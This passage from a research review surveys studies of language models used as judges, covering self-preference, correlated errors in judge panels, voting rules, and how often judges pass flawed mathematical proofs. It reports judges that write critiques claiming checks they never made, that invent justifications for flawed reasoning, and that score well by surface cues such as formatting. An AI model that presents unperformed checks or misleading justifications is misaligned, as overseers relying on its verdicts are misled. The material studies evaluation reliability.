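None of these requests had strict rules, so the study can't show whether self-preference leads a judge to pass broken answers. Krumdick and colleagues have more relevant evidence. On average, their judges were more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, whatever reference they had. But a judge marking its own wrong answer has already got that question wrong, while it may well know the right answer to a question that another model got wrong. Missing knowledge could therefore produce much of the gap without any favouritism. The gap was smaller when the judge had a correct human-written reference, which fits this explanation.

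### Why a written critique proves little

A judge usually explains its verdict, but even a detailed explanation doesn't prove that it checked the answer. A language model can write "I checked each rule" without having checked any, because it writes a critique by predicting one piece of text after another, based on everything in its prompt. The prompt includes the answer and any argument in it for its own correctness, so the critique can easily repeat that argument approvingly.

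Some critiques are plainly false. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges a wrong reference, the judges sometimes approved a correct answer on the false grounds that it matched the reference.

A judge can also carry out a real check of the wrong thing. One of the shuffled solutions in the study by Sun and colleagues calculated how many hours Jake had left of a 52-hour television show, but used the total for Monday to Wednesday before calculating it. GPT 5.4 first marked the final answer, 19 hours, as correct. It then recalculated every figure, described the order as "somewhat scrambled", reported "no real logical flaw" and gave full marks. The arithmetic in this critique is correct, and a reader would probably trust it.

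Sun and colleagues had another model sort the judges' written reasoning by type. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the solution's instead of following the solution step by step. Some missed the flaw, and others noticed something odd but invented a justification for it. The invented justifications disappeared when the final answer was wrong. This sorting is rough, since the researchers checked only 20 cases by hand and agreed with the model on 80% of them.

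They also ran a more direct test on three small models whose internal activity they could inspect. When they replaced the activity produced by a valid final answer with the activity produced by an invalid one, the verdicts flipped. The final answer was therefore helping to determine a verdict that was supposed to be about the reasoning. The same mechanism is likely in closed models such as GPT 5.4, but it is unconfirmed because nobody outside the companies can run this test on them. It would matter most for proofs, where the problem usually states the conclusion, so even a bad proof ends with the right one.

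Asking a judge to write out more checks does not necessarily help. Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging a Python program. It then passed fewer wrong programs (30.3%, down from 36.5%) but failed more correct ones (36.2%, up from 20.3%), and its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The "correct code" comment still raised the share of wrong programs it passed by 6.7 percentage points.

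### Is checking easier than solving?

A common argument for LLM judges is that checking an answer takes less skill than finding one. This is true for some tasks. Twenty talks can go in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, so finding one that obeys every rule may take a long search, but checking a proposed order takes only one quick test per rule. Similarly, the prime factors of a very large number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them together. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions a fixed procedure can confirm quickly, however hard they are to find.

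A small change to the task can make checking an answer as hard as finding one. It is easy to check that a timetable obeys the rules, but checking that it is the best possible timetable means ruling out every better one. If the answer to an accounting question is only a number, the judge has to repeat the calculation to check it. A program can look right and fail on an input that nobody tried. If a written proof skips a step, the reader has to supply it, which can be as hard as it was to find originally.

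The results from Krumdick and colleagues directly test the argument. If checking were much easier than solving, judges would grade well even on questions they could not answer. On those questions, they barely did better than chance when marking single answers without a reference. They did somewhat better when choosing between a right and a wrong answer, with Llama 3.3 70B reaching a kappa of 0.39 and GPT-4o 0.30. These scores show only a small ability to check beyond the ability to solve. Many of the questions required calculations with no quick way to confirm the result, so the test doesn't rule out a larger advantage for checking on timetables or puzzles.

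A quick check only helps if the judge carries it out. A program that tests an order of talks applies every rule it contains, but a language model reading the same order in prose can give a verdict without applying all of the rules, or even any of them.

People do seem to find checking easier. Sun and colleagues asked 195 American adults to solve school-level problems and to grade solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the flawed solutions, a much smaller gap than the models showed. They also spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models generated more text to grade the flawed solutions than to solve the problems. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because the models were also given harder problems, on which their grading was worse. People also did little better than chance at noticing missing steps.

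Sun and colleagues attribute the models' weakness to training that rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it. This is plausible, but their finding that process reward models failed in similar ways on the damaged solutions complicates it, because developers train those models specifically to judge individual steps of reasoning.

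## What does it show when several judges agree?

Agreement between judges is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict 25% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when two or three of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 15.6%. With nine such judges, the probability falls to 4.9%. But if all the judges err on the same answers, the majority is wrong 25% of the time however many of them vote. The difference is larger for unanimous verdicts. Three independent judges would all be wrong on only 1.6% of answers, compared with 25% for judges who make identical errors.

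### Agreement on rankings and on single answers

Song and colleagues studied agreement between judges on 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, ranging from fiction to financial reports. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored the answers of 32 language models. Each judge ran at 11 temperature settings, which control how much a model's output varies at random, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

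The judges agreed almost perfectly on which models wrote best, with an average correlation of 0.99 between their rankings, where 1 means identical rankings. They agreed less on single answers, where the correlation between their scores was 0.72. Agreement was 0.67 on a measure that also counts one judge scoring consistently higher than another as disagreement.

Averaging explains much of this gap, which Song and colleagues call a paradox. Each model's rank is based on 100 answers, so disagreements about single answers mostly cancel out. The models were also easy to tell apart. Models with no training in following instructions averaged 3.05 out of 10, and models trained to reason averaged 5.96. Rankings can therefore correlate at 0.99 even if many verdicts on individual answers are doubtful.

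Stable rankings can't rule out errors that all the judges share. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks at the level of a magistrate's exam, four judges scored the answers. Leaving out any one judge moved no model by more than two places in the ranking, but the paper cautions that all four might reward formal language or miss the same subtle legal errors.

Song and colleagues also found that judges agreed less about the answers of better models. At temperature zero, the correlation between judges' scores was 0.81 for raw models and 0.76 for reasoning models. The researchers suggest that surface features are enough to identify bad writing but not to separate good from very good. The drop could also occur because good answers get similar scores, and a narrower range of scores lowers a correlation even if the judges differ by the same number of points.

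### Does shared knowledge or a shared marking scheme produce agreement?

Song and colleagues suspected that judges agree because they all reward formatting, fluency and a confident tone. To test this, they wrote a prompt with four stages:

1. Before reading the answer, the judge writes down what it knows about the field, including quality standards and common pitfalls.
2. It lists biases it might have, such as a preference for length, and ways to counter them.
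3. It writes its own marking scheme for the task. For a Gothic horror story, "atmospheric dread construction" appeared where the standard scheme had "suspense".
4. It scores each criterion, cites evidence from the text and checks whether any of the listed biases affected the score.

When Song and colleagues used the prompt, agreement between the judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 on answers from Qwen3-235B. They concluded that the earlier agreement had been largely superficial, and that knowledge had made the judges engage with the substance of the answers, where they really disagreed.

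This inference is doubtful because the prompt not only made the judges recall relevant knowledge but also gave each of them a different marking scheme. Two teachers who mark an essay against different schemes will disagree more, whether or not either has thought harder about it.

Another experiment in the study helps to separate the two. When each judge wrote its own whole scheme, agreement was 0.22 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.25 for Qwen3-235B. These figures are lower than those in the main comparison, although the prompt appears to be the same. The researchers then gave all the judges the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) and let each judge write its own criteria under them. Agreement rose to 0.54 and 0.70. The average, 0.62, is close to the 0.66 the judges had reached with the original prompt, so most of the lost agreement seems to have come from the different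 schemes. Sharing a complete scheme written by Claude made no consistent further difference.

Song and colleagues calculate that the shared headings account for about 62% of the judges' agreement, and they regard this part as artificial. Their result is a good reason to distrust high agreement between judges who shared a scheme. But exam boards give examiners a common scheme so that they will mark the same things, and the resulting agreement isn't generally considered artificial.

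The researchers' main defence is that the effect depended on the subject. With the four-stage prompt, agreement rose by 0.22 on education tasks and 0.27 on academic ones, but fell by 0.06 on literature. Random noise would have lowered agreement in every subject, but different marking schemes would not, because judges that draw on established professional standards are likely to write similar schemes.

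Song and colleagues acknowledge that, without human marks, their study can't establish which prompt made the judges more accurate. The study also covers only writing. Two judges can reasonably disagree about how much dread a horror story needs, but not about whether a schedule puts talk C in slot 2.

Their best-known example, the highly rated pitch for a kind of tutoring business that China had banned, is also less clear than it looks. After the four-stage prompt, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's was 3.7, while Gemini's was still 9.9. The paper's summary describes a company that tutors schoolchildren for profit, but the longer comments from Claude and GPT-5.1 describe a platform for vocational education and criticize the pitch for not explaining how the business complies. Both judges' comments also criticize the pitch for ignoring the ban, whereas Gemini's praise it for turning policy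 constraints into an advantage. At least one judge seems to have misdescribed the document.

### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far panels of language models fall short of that ideal, using a formula from survey statistics:

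effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel counts as k votes when φ is 0 and as one vote when φ is 1.

Kohli gave nine judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges.

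"Wrong" means that the verdict differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the errors are therefore debatable, but ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. On RewardBench's pairs of answers, the panel was worth 2.0 votes, and its accuracy of 92.7% was below the best judge's 95.5%. Two obvious remedies, asking the judges to reason step by step and keeping only the best judge from each company, made the judges' errors more alike.

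Other studies give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check labels for online shopping, found that votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt carried about as much information as 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted the winners of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users. Sixteen votes carried as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes, and the judges agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes.

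Panels can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, and a developer without labelled answers can't know which single judge is best. But the gain from using a panel is often small or absent. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested two methods in which several AI agents jointly evaluate software work, and neither consistently improved on the judges from the original studies.

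### Why do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce 33%, but some wrong options are much more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently would agree more often than that. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A panel of the strongest available models may therefore be less independent than its mix of companies suggests.

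Shared errors also distort scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a differently designed judge would make different mistakes. The judge was Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They compared it with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of material that people had already rated, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. On all seven sets that used rating scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For example, on ratings of assistant replies, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 with people, measured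 by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 84 errors on rating scales about which Jev had been most confident. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, whereas 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. However, among the "errors" on items that several people had rated, most were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges might share a blind spot, or they might all lack a convention that the raters knew but the written criteria omitted. Either way, a vote among them couldn't recover the human label. No jury did significantly better than the most accurate single judge.

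Judges on a panel also share an influence that ordinary voters don't, because they all read the same answer and the same argument for it. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) removed this influence by having four models from different companies solve each problem without seeing one another's work or the answers under review. When all four reached the same result, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. On 674 olympiad problems with 12 candidate answers each, following the panel led to a correct choice 72.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% when a single model scored the candidates.

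Liu calls the share of problems on which every model gives the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no vote can detect those errors. It was 0.4% on MATH-500 and 3.0% on GPQA. The panel answered only 37% of the GPQA questions correctly, which is very low for such models, so the GPQA figures may not hold in a better set-up. The method also needs problems with a single final answer. Four models could, for example, produce four different but correct timetables for the talks A, B, C and D.

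### Which voting rule reduces which error?

A panel can use decision rules other than majority vote. The table shows how three of them would perform if the judges erred independently, with each judge passing 25% of wrong answers and failing 10% of correct ones.

| Rule | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 25% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| Pass only if all three pass | 1.6% | 27.1% |
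| Fail only if all three fail | 57.8% | 0.1% |

If the judges made identical errors, every row of the table would show 25% and 10%. Real panels fall somewhere between that case and the one in the table, so strict rules protect less than the table shows.

Jain and colleagues, whose judges were too lenient with feedback on student code, tried a minority veto, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. It also reduced the maximum error in the panel's estimates of how often a model gave valid feedback, from 4.8 percentage points with a majority vote to 2.8. However, more than two thirds of the invalid feedback still got through. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four votes worked best, so anyone using the rule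 for another task would need labels too.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested a stricter rule, under which a proof passes only if every judge passes it. Three inexpensive models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, marked 1,000 olympiad proofs using a reference solution. Human experts had marked the same proofs from 0 to 7. Grayzel counted a human mark of 6 or more as a pass, and 341 proofs met that standard.

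Under a majority vote, the panel passed about 16% of the proofs that should have failed and failed about 9% of those that should have passed. When a pass had to be unanimous, the panel passed about 7% of the proofs that should have failed, but failed 22% of those that should have passed. Unanimous passes were more reliable, with 85.5% of them correct, compared with 74.4% of passes under the majority vote. Of the 45 proofs wrongly passed under the unanimous rule, 32 were near misses with a human mark of 4 or 5. The judges could not give a middle mark like these because they were limited to 0, 1, 6 or 7.

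Grayzel predicted that the unanimous rule would agree best with the experts on 600 proofs he had set aside. Instead, it tied with the majority vote at 87.3% agreement, though it again passed fewer bad proofs and failed more good ones. The same tradeoff appeared on a second benchmark of 435 proofs, where the downside of unanimity was larger and the panel failed 41.5% of the good proofs.

The number of judges mattered less than how strict they were. Adding Gemma, a lenient judge, to a panel of the other two changed the verdict on just one proof in 1,000. Running a single model several times had a similar effect, though this filters out only the passes that happen by chance. On a 200-proof sample, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 85.1% of proofs on average over four runs, and on 88.8% when a proof needed three passing runs to pass.

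MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem. It uses LLM judges to look for faults in its products' output, such as false claims or excessive praise, and its staff review whatever the judges flag. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that over six months the judges flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations, and that a second model failed to confirm 94% of those flags. When a supplier updated one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not got worse. When real faults are this rare, even a small false rejection rate can make most flags false alarms. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, a judge that wrongly fails 1% of good outputs will raise about ten false alarms for every real fault.

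The company therefore required a unanimous fail for most of its judges. The same judge examines an output up to five times, and staff see a flag in their main queue only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, so it usually takes little more than a single run. Rohlfs and colleagues tested 21 such judges, each checking for one kind of fault, on 2,482 invented cases. False alarms fell from 3,978 to 45, and confirmed faults rose from 24 to 43.

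Requiring unanimity explains only part of the improvement. The team also rewrote the marking schemes to reserve a fail for clear faults, and chose a judge model for each kind of fault. When it tested panels without these other changes on three of the judges, going from one run to three reduced flags by about 40%. Five of the 21 judges still run only once. A unanimous-fail rule can only remove flags, so it can't explain why the team found more real faults than before.

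Under this rule, a single lenient run lets a fault through. To check for this, the team wrote 570 examples of blatant faults, and the new set-up caught all of them. Nobody measured how many subtler faults it missed. Rohlfs and colleagues accept that risk for a queue that guides product changes, but they warn against using the rule to moderate live conversations. The rule would suit a benchmark of proofs or timetables even less, because one mistaken pass would accept a broken answer.

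## How often do judges pass wrong mathematical proofs?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, judges passed from about 5% to 75% of the flawed proofs they read. The judges differed in quality, but the studies also differed in what they counted as a flaw. One invalid step can void a proof even if the others are sound, so somebody has to read all of it unless it is in a formal language that a computer can check. Comparing final answers doesn't help, since even a bad proof usually ends with the right answer.

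*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from university algebra. One step of the problem was to show that a function that preserves addition and multiplication leaves every fraction unchanged. An OpenAI model's proof of this step assumed the conclusion. A human expert noticed and gave half marks. All seven LLM judges missed the circular step, and some, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, gave full marks. The assumed claim is true and well known, so a judge that checked only whether each sentence was true would have found no error.

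### How many flawed proofs get through?

The example comes from QEDBench, a set of 272 late undergraduate and early graduate problems in ten subjects. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1. A mark of 0.9 or more, which allows for a minor oversight, counted as a pass. Seven judges then marked the same proofs using a marking scheme for each problem.

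The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts most closely across the ten subjects, still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones.

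These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. A judge that gave 0.9 where the expert gave 0.75, the next mark down, counted as passing a flawed proof, even though 0.75 means a small error that does not affect the rest of the proof. Some of the experts' deductions are also debatable. One expert marked down a proof about graphs (networks of points and lines) for assuming that the graph was finite, as many textbooks do throughout, while nearly all the judges gave it full marks. The prompt also asked for a bare score first and a justification only afterwards, so judges without built-in reasoning, such as Llama 4 Maverick, had no room to work through the proof before scoring it.

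*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, on 48 proofs that all contained critical errors. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, wrote the proofs, 24 for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). GPT-5 judged seven of them correct, a false acceptance rate of 14.6%. Its accuracy was 41 out of 48, or 85.4%, although the paper prints 87.2%. Neither showing GPT-5 a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts solved the problem.

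With so few proofs, the true rate could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high. The 48 proofs may also have been unusually persuasive. The methods that produced them generate many attempts and keep the one a judge model rates best, so they favour errors that a judge is likely to miss.

Newer judges did better in an April 2026 study. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested six models on three sets of human-graded olympiad proofs. The judges saw only the problem and the proof, and returned a pass or a fail. The largest set, of 1,000 proofs, comes from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* by Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), who built it while preparing Google's Gemini for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

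On this set, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning passed only 5% of the flawed proofs. That is a strong result, because Naik and colleagues counted a proof as flawed if it lost even one of its seven marks, and about a quarter of the set are almost correct proofs with minor errors. But every judge in the comparison marked at least 14% of the correct proofs as flawed.

Naik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether smaller, cheaper models could do the same job. They found that GPT-OSS-120B made two typical mistakes. It sometimes repeated the flawed argument and declared it valid, and sometimes supplied the missing argument itself and then credited the proof with it. One of their remedies made use of the second habit by telling the judge to try to repair the proof, and to fail it if it needed repairs. Their final method runs eight different prompts, one of them five times, and passes a proof if at least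 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

With this method, GPT-OSS-120B passed 14% of the flawed proofs and failed 14% of the correct ones. GPT-5.2 passed 5% of the flawed proofs. The paper describes 14% as "well below" 5%, but the error is probably in the wording and not the figures, since the larger models passed fewer flawed proofs throughout the study. Naik and colleagues conclude that the strongest models are not essential for checking proofs. Their evidence supports this for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a judge passes and the share of flawed proofs it fails. The six models scored between 76.6% and 87.7% on this measure even without the special prompts. But passing 14% of flawed proofs instead of 5% is a large difference for someone who mainly wants to keep wrong proofs out.

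| Study | Judge | Proofs | Flawed proofs passed | Correct proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | University | 74.8% | about 2% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | University | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Pro | University | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | GPT-5 | Two USAMO problems | 14.6% | no correct proofs |
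| Naik and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, 12 runs | Olympiad | 14% | 14% |
| Naik and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Olympiad | 5% | 14% or more |

The two approximate figures follow from the judges' overall pass rates. GPT-5.2 Pro is the more powerful version of GPT-5.2, so the gap between 38% and 5% must come mainly from the tests. Naik and colleagues told the judge to look for errors and to give an analysis before its verdict. QEDBench asked for a score on a scale that passed one kind of small mistake and failed another. The tests also cover different subjects, and university proofs leave out more, which makes it harder to tell a legitimate omission from a gap.

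### How close are judges to human graders?

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable evidence for language models as judges. Thirteen graders, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' olympiad selection, marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. Six models had written the proofs for 1,010 competition problems, and 43% of the proofs were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 90.8% of the proofs it judged. Two people grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time.

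If the graders err independently, 90.4% agreement means that each is wrong about 5% of the time. The same calculation puts GPT-5's error rate at about 5%. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore due to mistakes in the human labels, so, as Mahdavi and colleagues point out, the corpus can no longer separate strong judges.

Mahdavi and colleagues also found that a grader can score well on the corpus without understanding any mathematics. They wrote a rule that passes a proof only if it contains a line of three hyphens and its problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65.1% of the time, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 61.4%. It works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which write more correct proofs than the others, often separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the texts was right 75.3%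 of the time, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 70.6%.

GPT-5 is far more accurate than any of these tricks, so it must have been doing more than using them. But a judge can still score higher on a mixed set by recognising the topic or the author. To remove this advantage, Mahdavi and colleagues built a second test from problems with numerical answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for each problem. They then trained a smaller judge, Qwen3-30B, on the corpus and tested it on both kinds of material.

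After training, the share of the judge's passes that were correct rose from 22.9% to 54.0% on a separate set of competition proofs, but only from 60.4% to 62.6% on the balanced test. On the balanced test, the judge became much stricter, passing 17.2% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67.4%, but it was hardly better at telling right from wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had learned to spot missing justifications and other faults of style rather than false mathematics.

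### Marking proofs out of seven

Olympiads usually mark proofs from 0 to 7, so that an incomplete proof can earn credit for progress. A judge using this scale must decide how much an error matters as well as whether there is one. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested judges on this scale in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Three models wrote 435 proofs for 145 competition problems, and five experts marked them. When two experts marked the same proof, their marks differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time.

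Every judge was too generous when given only the problem and the proof. The table shows how many points each judge's average mark was above the experts' average, with and without a reference solution and marking scheme.

| Judge | Problem and proof only | With reference and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.73 |
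| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.82 |

o3 was too generous mainly to bad proofs. Without the grading materials, it over-scored proofs worth 0 to 2 marks by an average of 1.7 points, but gave good proofs 0.8 points less than it did with the materials. Ma and colleagues conclude that the judge could not measure how much progress a proof had made, so its marks moved towards the middle of the scale.

They also read the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without the materials differed most, by at least four points. In 80% of these, the proof was polished but contained a fundamental logical error. For a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition, o3 without the materials called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With the reference and marking scheme, it found that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1. The 80% comes from comparing o3's marks with each other, not with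 the experts' marks. It also doesn't measure how often polish misleads a judge, because strong models present nearly all their proofs well and more than 70% of the proofs in this set got fewer than 6 marks.

Ma and colleagues' best judge, ProofGrader, takes the median score of five o3 runs with both grading materials. It still scored 10.8% of the proofs too high by more than one point, and 12.2% too low by more than one point. It often treated a fatal error as a missing detail. For example, one proof relied on the false claim that an expression is never negative. Simple counterexamples exist, but ProofGrader gave the proof partial credit as if the claim were true but unproved.

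### A test with planted errors

In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. For each new version, they drew a target mark at random, then damaged the parts of the solution that the marking scheme rewards until the proof deserved about that mark. Some planted errors were subtle, such as imprecise notation or a lemma used without justification. Errors in a fundamental step lost more marks because later steps depended on it. This produced 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions, and two experts marked each one independently.

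Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for marks on a scale. It counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of solutions to which one grader gave i marks and the other gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader awards each mark. A difference of one mark has a weight of 1/49, three marks 9/49, and seven marks, the maximum, 1. A judge that is consistently too generous gets a lower score even if it ranks the proofs perfectly.

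The two experts' marks agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 14 judges tested on these solutions reached 0.70, a common minimum for automatic marking in education, even with a reference solution and the full marking scheme. Without these materials, the best judge scored 0.53. Combining 16 runs of a judge by majority vote made its marks more consistent but only slightly more accurate. Two of the smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the grading materials because they often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content instead.

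Most of the judges in the detailed comparison were too generous. With full materials and 16 runs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave 1.38 marks too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 and Kimi K2.5 2.15. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash gave too few marks, by 0.62 on average. It also agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.64. Ospanov and colleagues improved some of these results by having a model defend every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rate its own defences. This raised Gemini's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average excess to 0.34 marks.

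The gap between the experts and the judges is probably larger than the reported difference in kappa, 0.76 against 0.70. With these weights, kappa equals one minus the average squared difference between the marks, divided by the average squared difference expected by chance. The difference expected by chance works out to 11 to 13 from the four judges' published errors but about 5 from the experts' figures, although everyone marked the same 48 solutions. The experts' kappa therefore seems to come from a different calculation, perhaps an average over the six problems. Calculated the same way as the judges' kappa, it would be about 0.9. The errors in marks also fit a larger gap, since the experts typically differed from each other by about 1 mark and the best judges missed the agreed mark by about 2.

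However, the sample contains 48 solutions to only six problems, so a gap of 0.1 between two judges could easily be due to chance. None of the four judges in the detailed comparison was among the strongest models available by October 2026. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than errors models make on their own, because the rest of each planted-error solution comes from a correct human solution.

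### Why do the studies disagree?

A judge can be poor at assigning partial credit and still pass few wrong proofs. One QEDBench submission only restated the theorem before breaking off in the middle of its first sentence. The human mark was 0, while five LLM judges gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. Those marks are far too high, but all five are below the pass mark, so a pass-or-fail test would have counted them as correct. In the planted-error study, a judge could find the error and still lower its agreement score by deducting two marks where the marking scheme deducted four. Without the scheme, the judge could not know the right deduction, so the figure of 0.53 partly measures how well it guesses someone else's marking policy.

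This also helps to explain why grading materials helped so much in one study and so little in another. A correct reference is enough to mark the short-answer questions that Krumdick and colleagues used, but it doesn't settle whether a different proof is valid. The judge still has to follow the new argument, and GPT-5 continued to pass wrong proofs even when given a reference. A marking scheme specifies how much an incomplete proof is worth. Ma and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the scheme, and that the reference alone helped less. When they replaced the experts' scheme with another one, o3's average error rose from 0.96 points to about 1.2. Some of the benefit therefore came from using the experts' grading policy rather than from assessing the mathematics better.

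The wording of the prompt also affects how often judges pass wrong proofs. With one strict prompt that required them to check the proof step by step, most of Naik and colleagues' judges passed almost no flawed proofs. But they also rejected so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Grayzel's panels of cheap judges faced the same tradeoff when all the judges had to agree to pass a proof. A false acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false rejection rate.

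The same judge can be useful or nearly useless depending on how many of the proofs are correct. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct proofs and 15% of wrong ones, the latter being roughly GPT-5's rate on the two USAMO problems. If 500 of 1,000 proofs are correct, it passes 450 correct proofs and 75 wrong ones, so 86% of its passes are right. If only 50 are correct, it passes 45 correct proofs and about 143 wrong ones, so 24% of its passes are right. Yet its accuracy over all 1,000 proofs barely changes, from 87.5% to 85%.

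The Open Proof Corpus, with 43% correct proofs, is close to the first case. Hard problems are closer to the second, and people most want automatic checks for them because few experts can check the proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues measured this effect on 204 proofs from recent competitions, few of them correct. With a general-purpose prompt, Qwen3-30B passed nearly every correct proof, but only 18.3% of the proofs it passed were correct. The strict step-by-step prompt raised that share to 57.6%, but the judge rejected about one in eight correct proofs.

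## How do judges perform on plans, computer tasks and legal rules?

Computer tasks allow a more direct test of LLM judges than proofs do, because a program can often check the finished work. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judging with program checks on 120 tasks in ordinary desktop software, such as filling in a spreadsheet or organising a library of references. Human annotators, an LLM judge and a set of checking programs assessed the same attempts by AI agents against the same checklists. The programs agreed with the human annotators on 113 tasks (94%), and the LLM judge agreed with them on 95 (79%).

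On single checklist items, the gap was smaller, at 97.3% for the programs and 92.2% for the judge. But OpenComputer's tasks have about seven items each, and an attempt succeeds only if it satisfies all of them. A judge that gets one item in 13 wrong therefore has several chances to misjudge each task.

### What could the program see?

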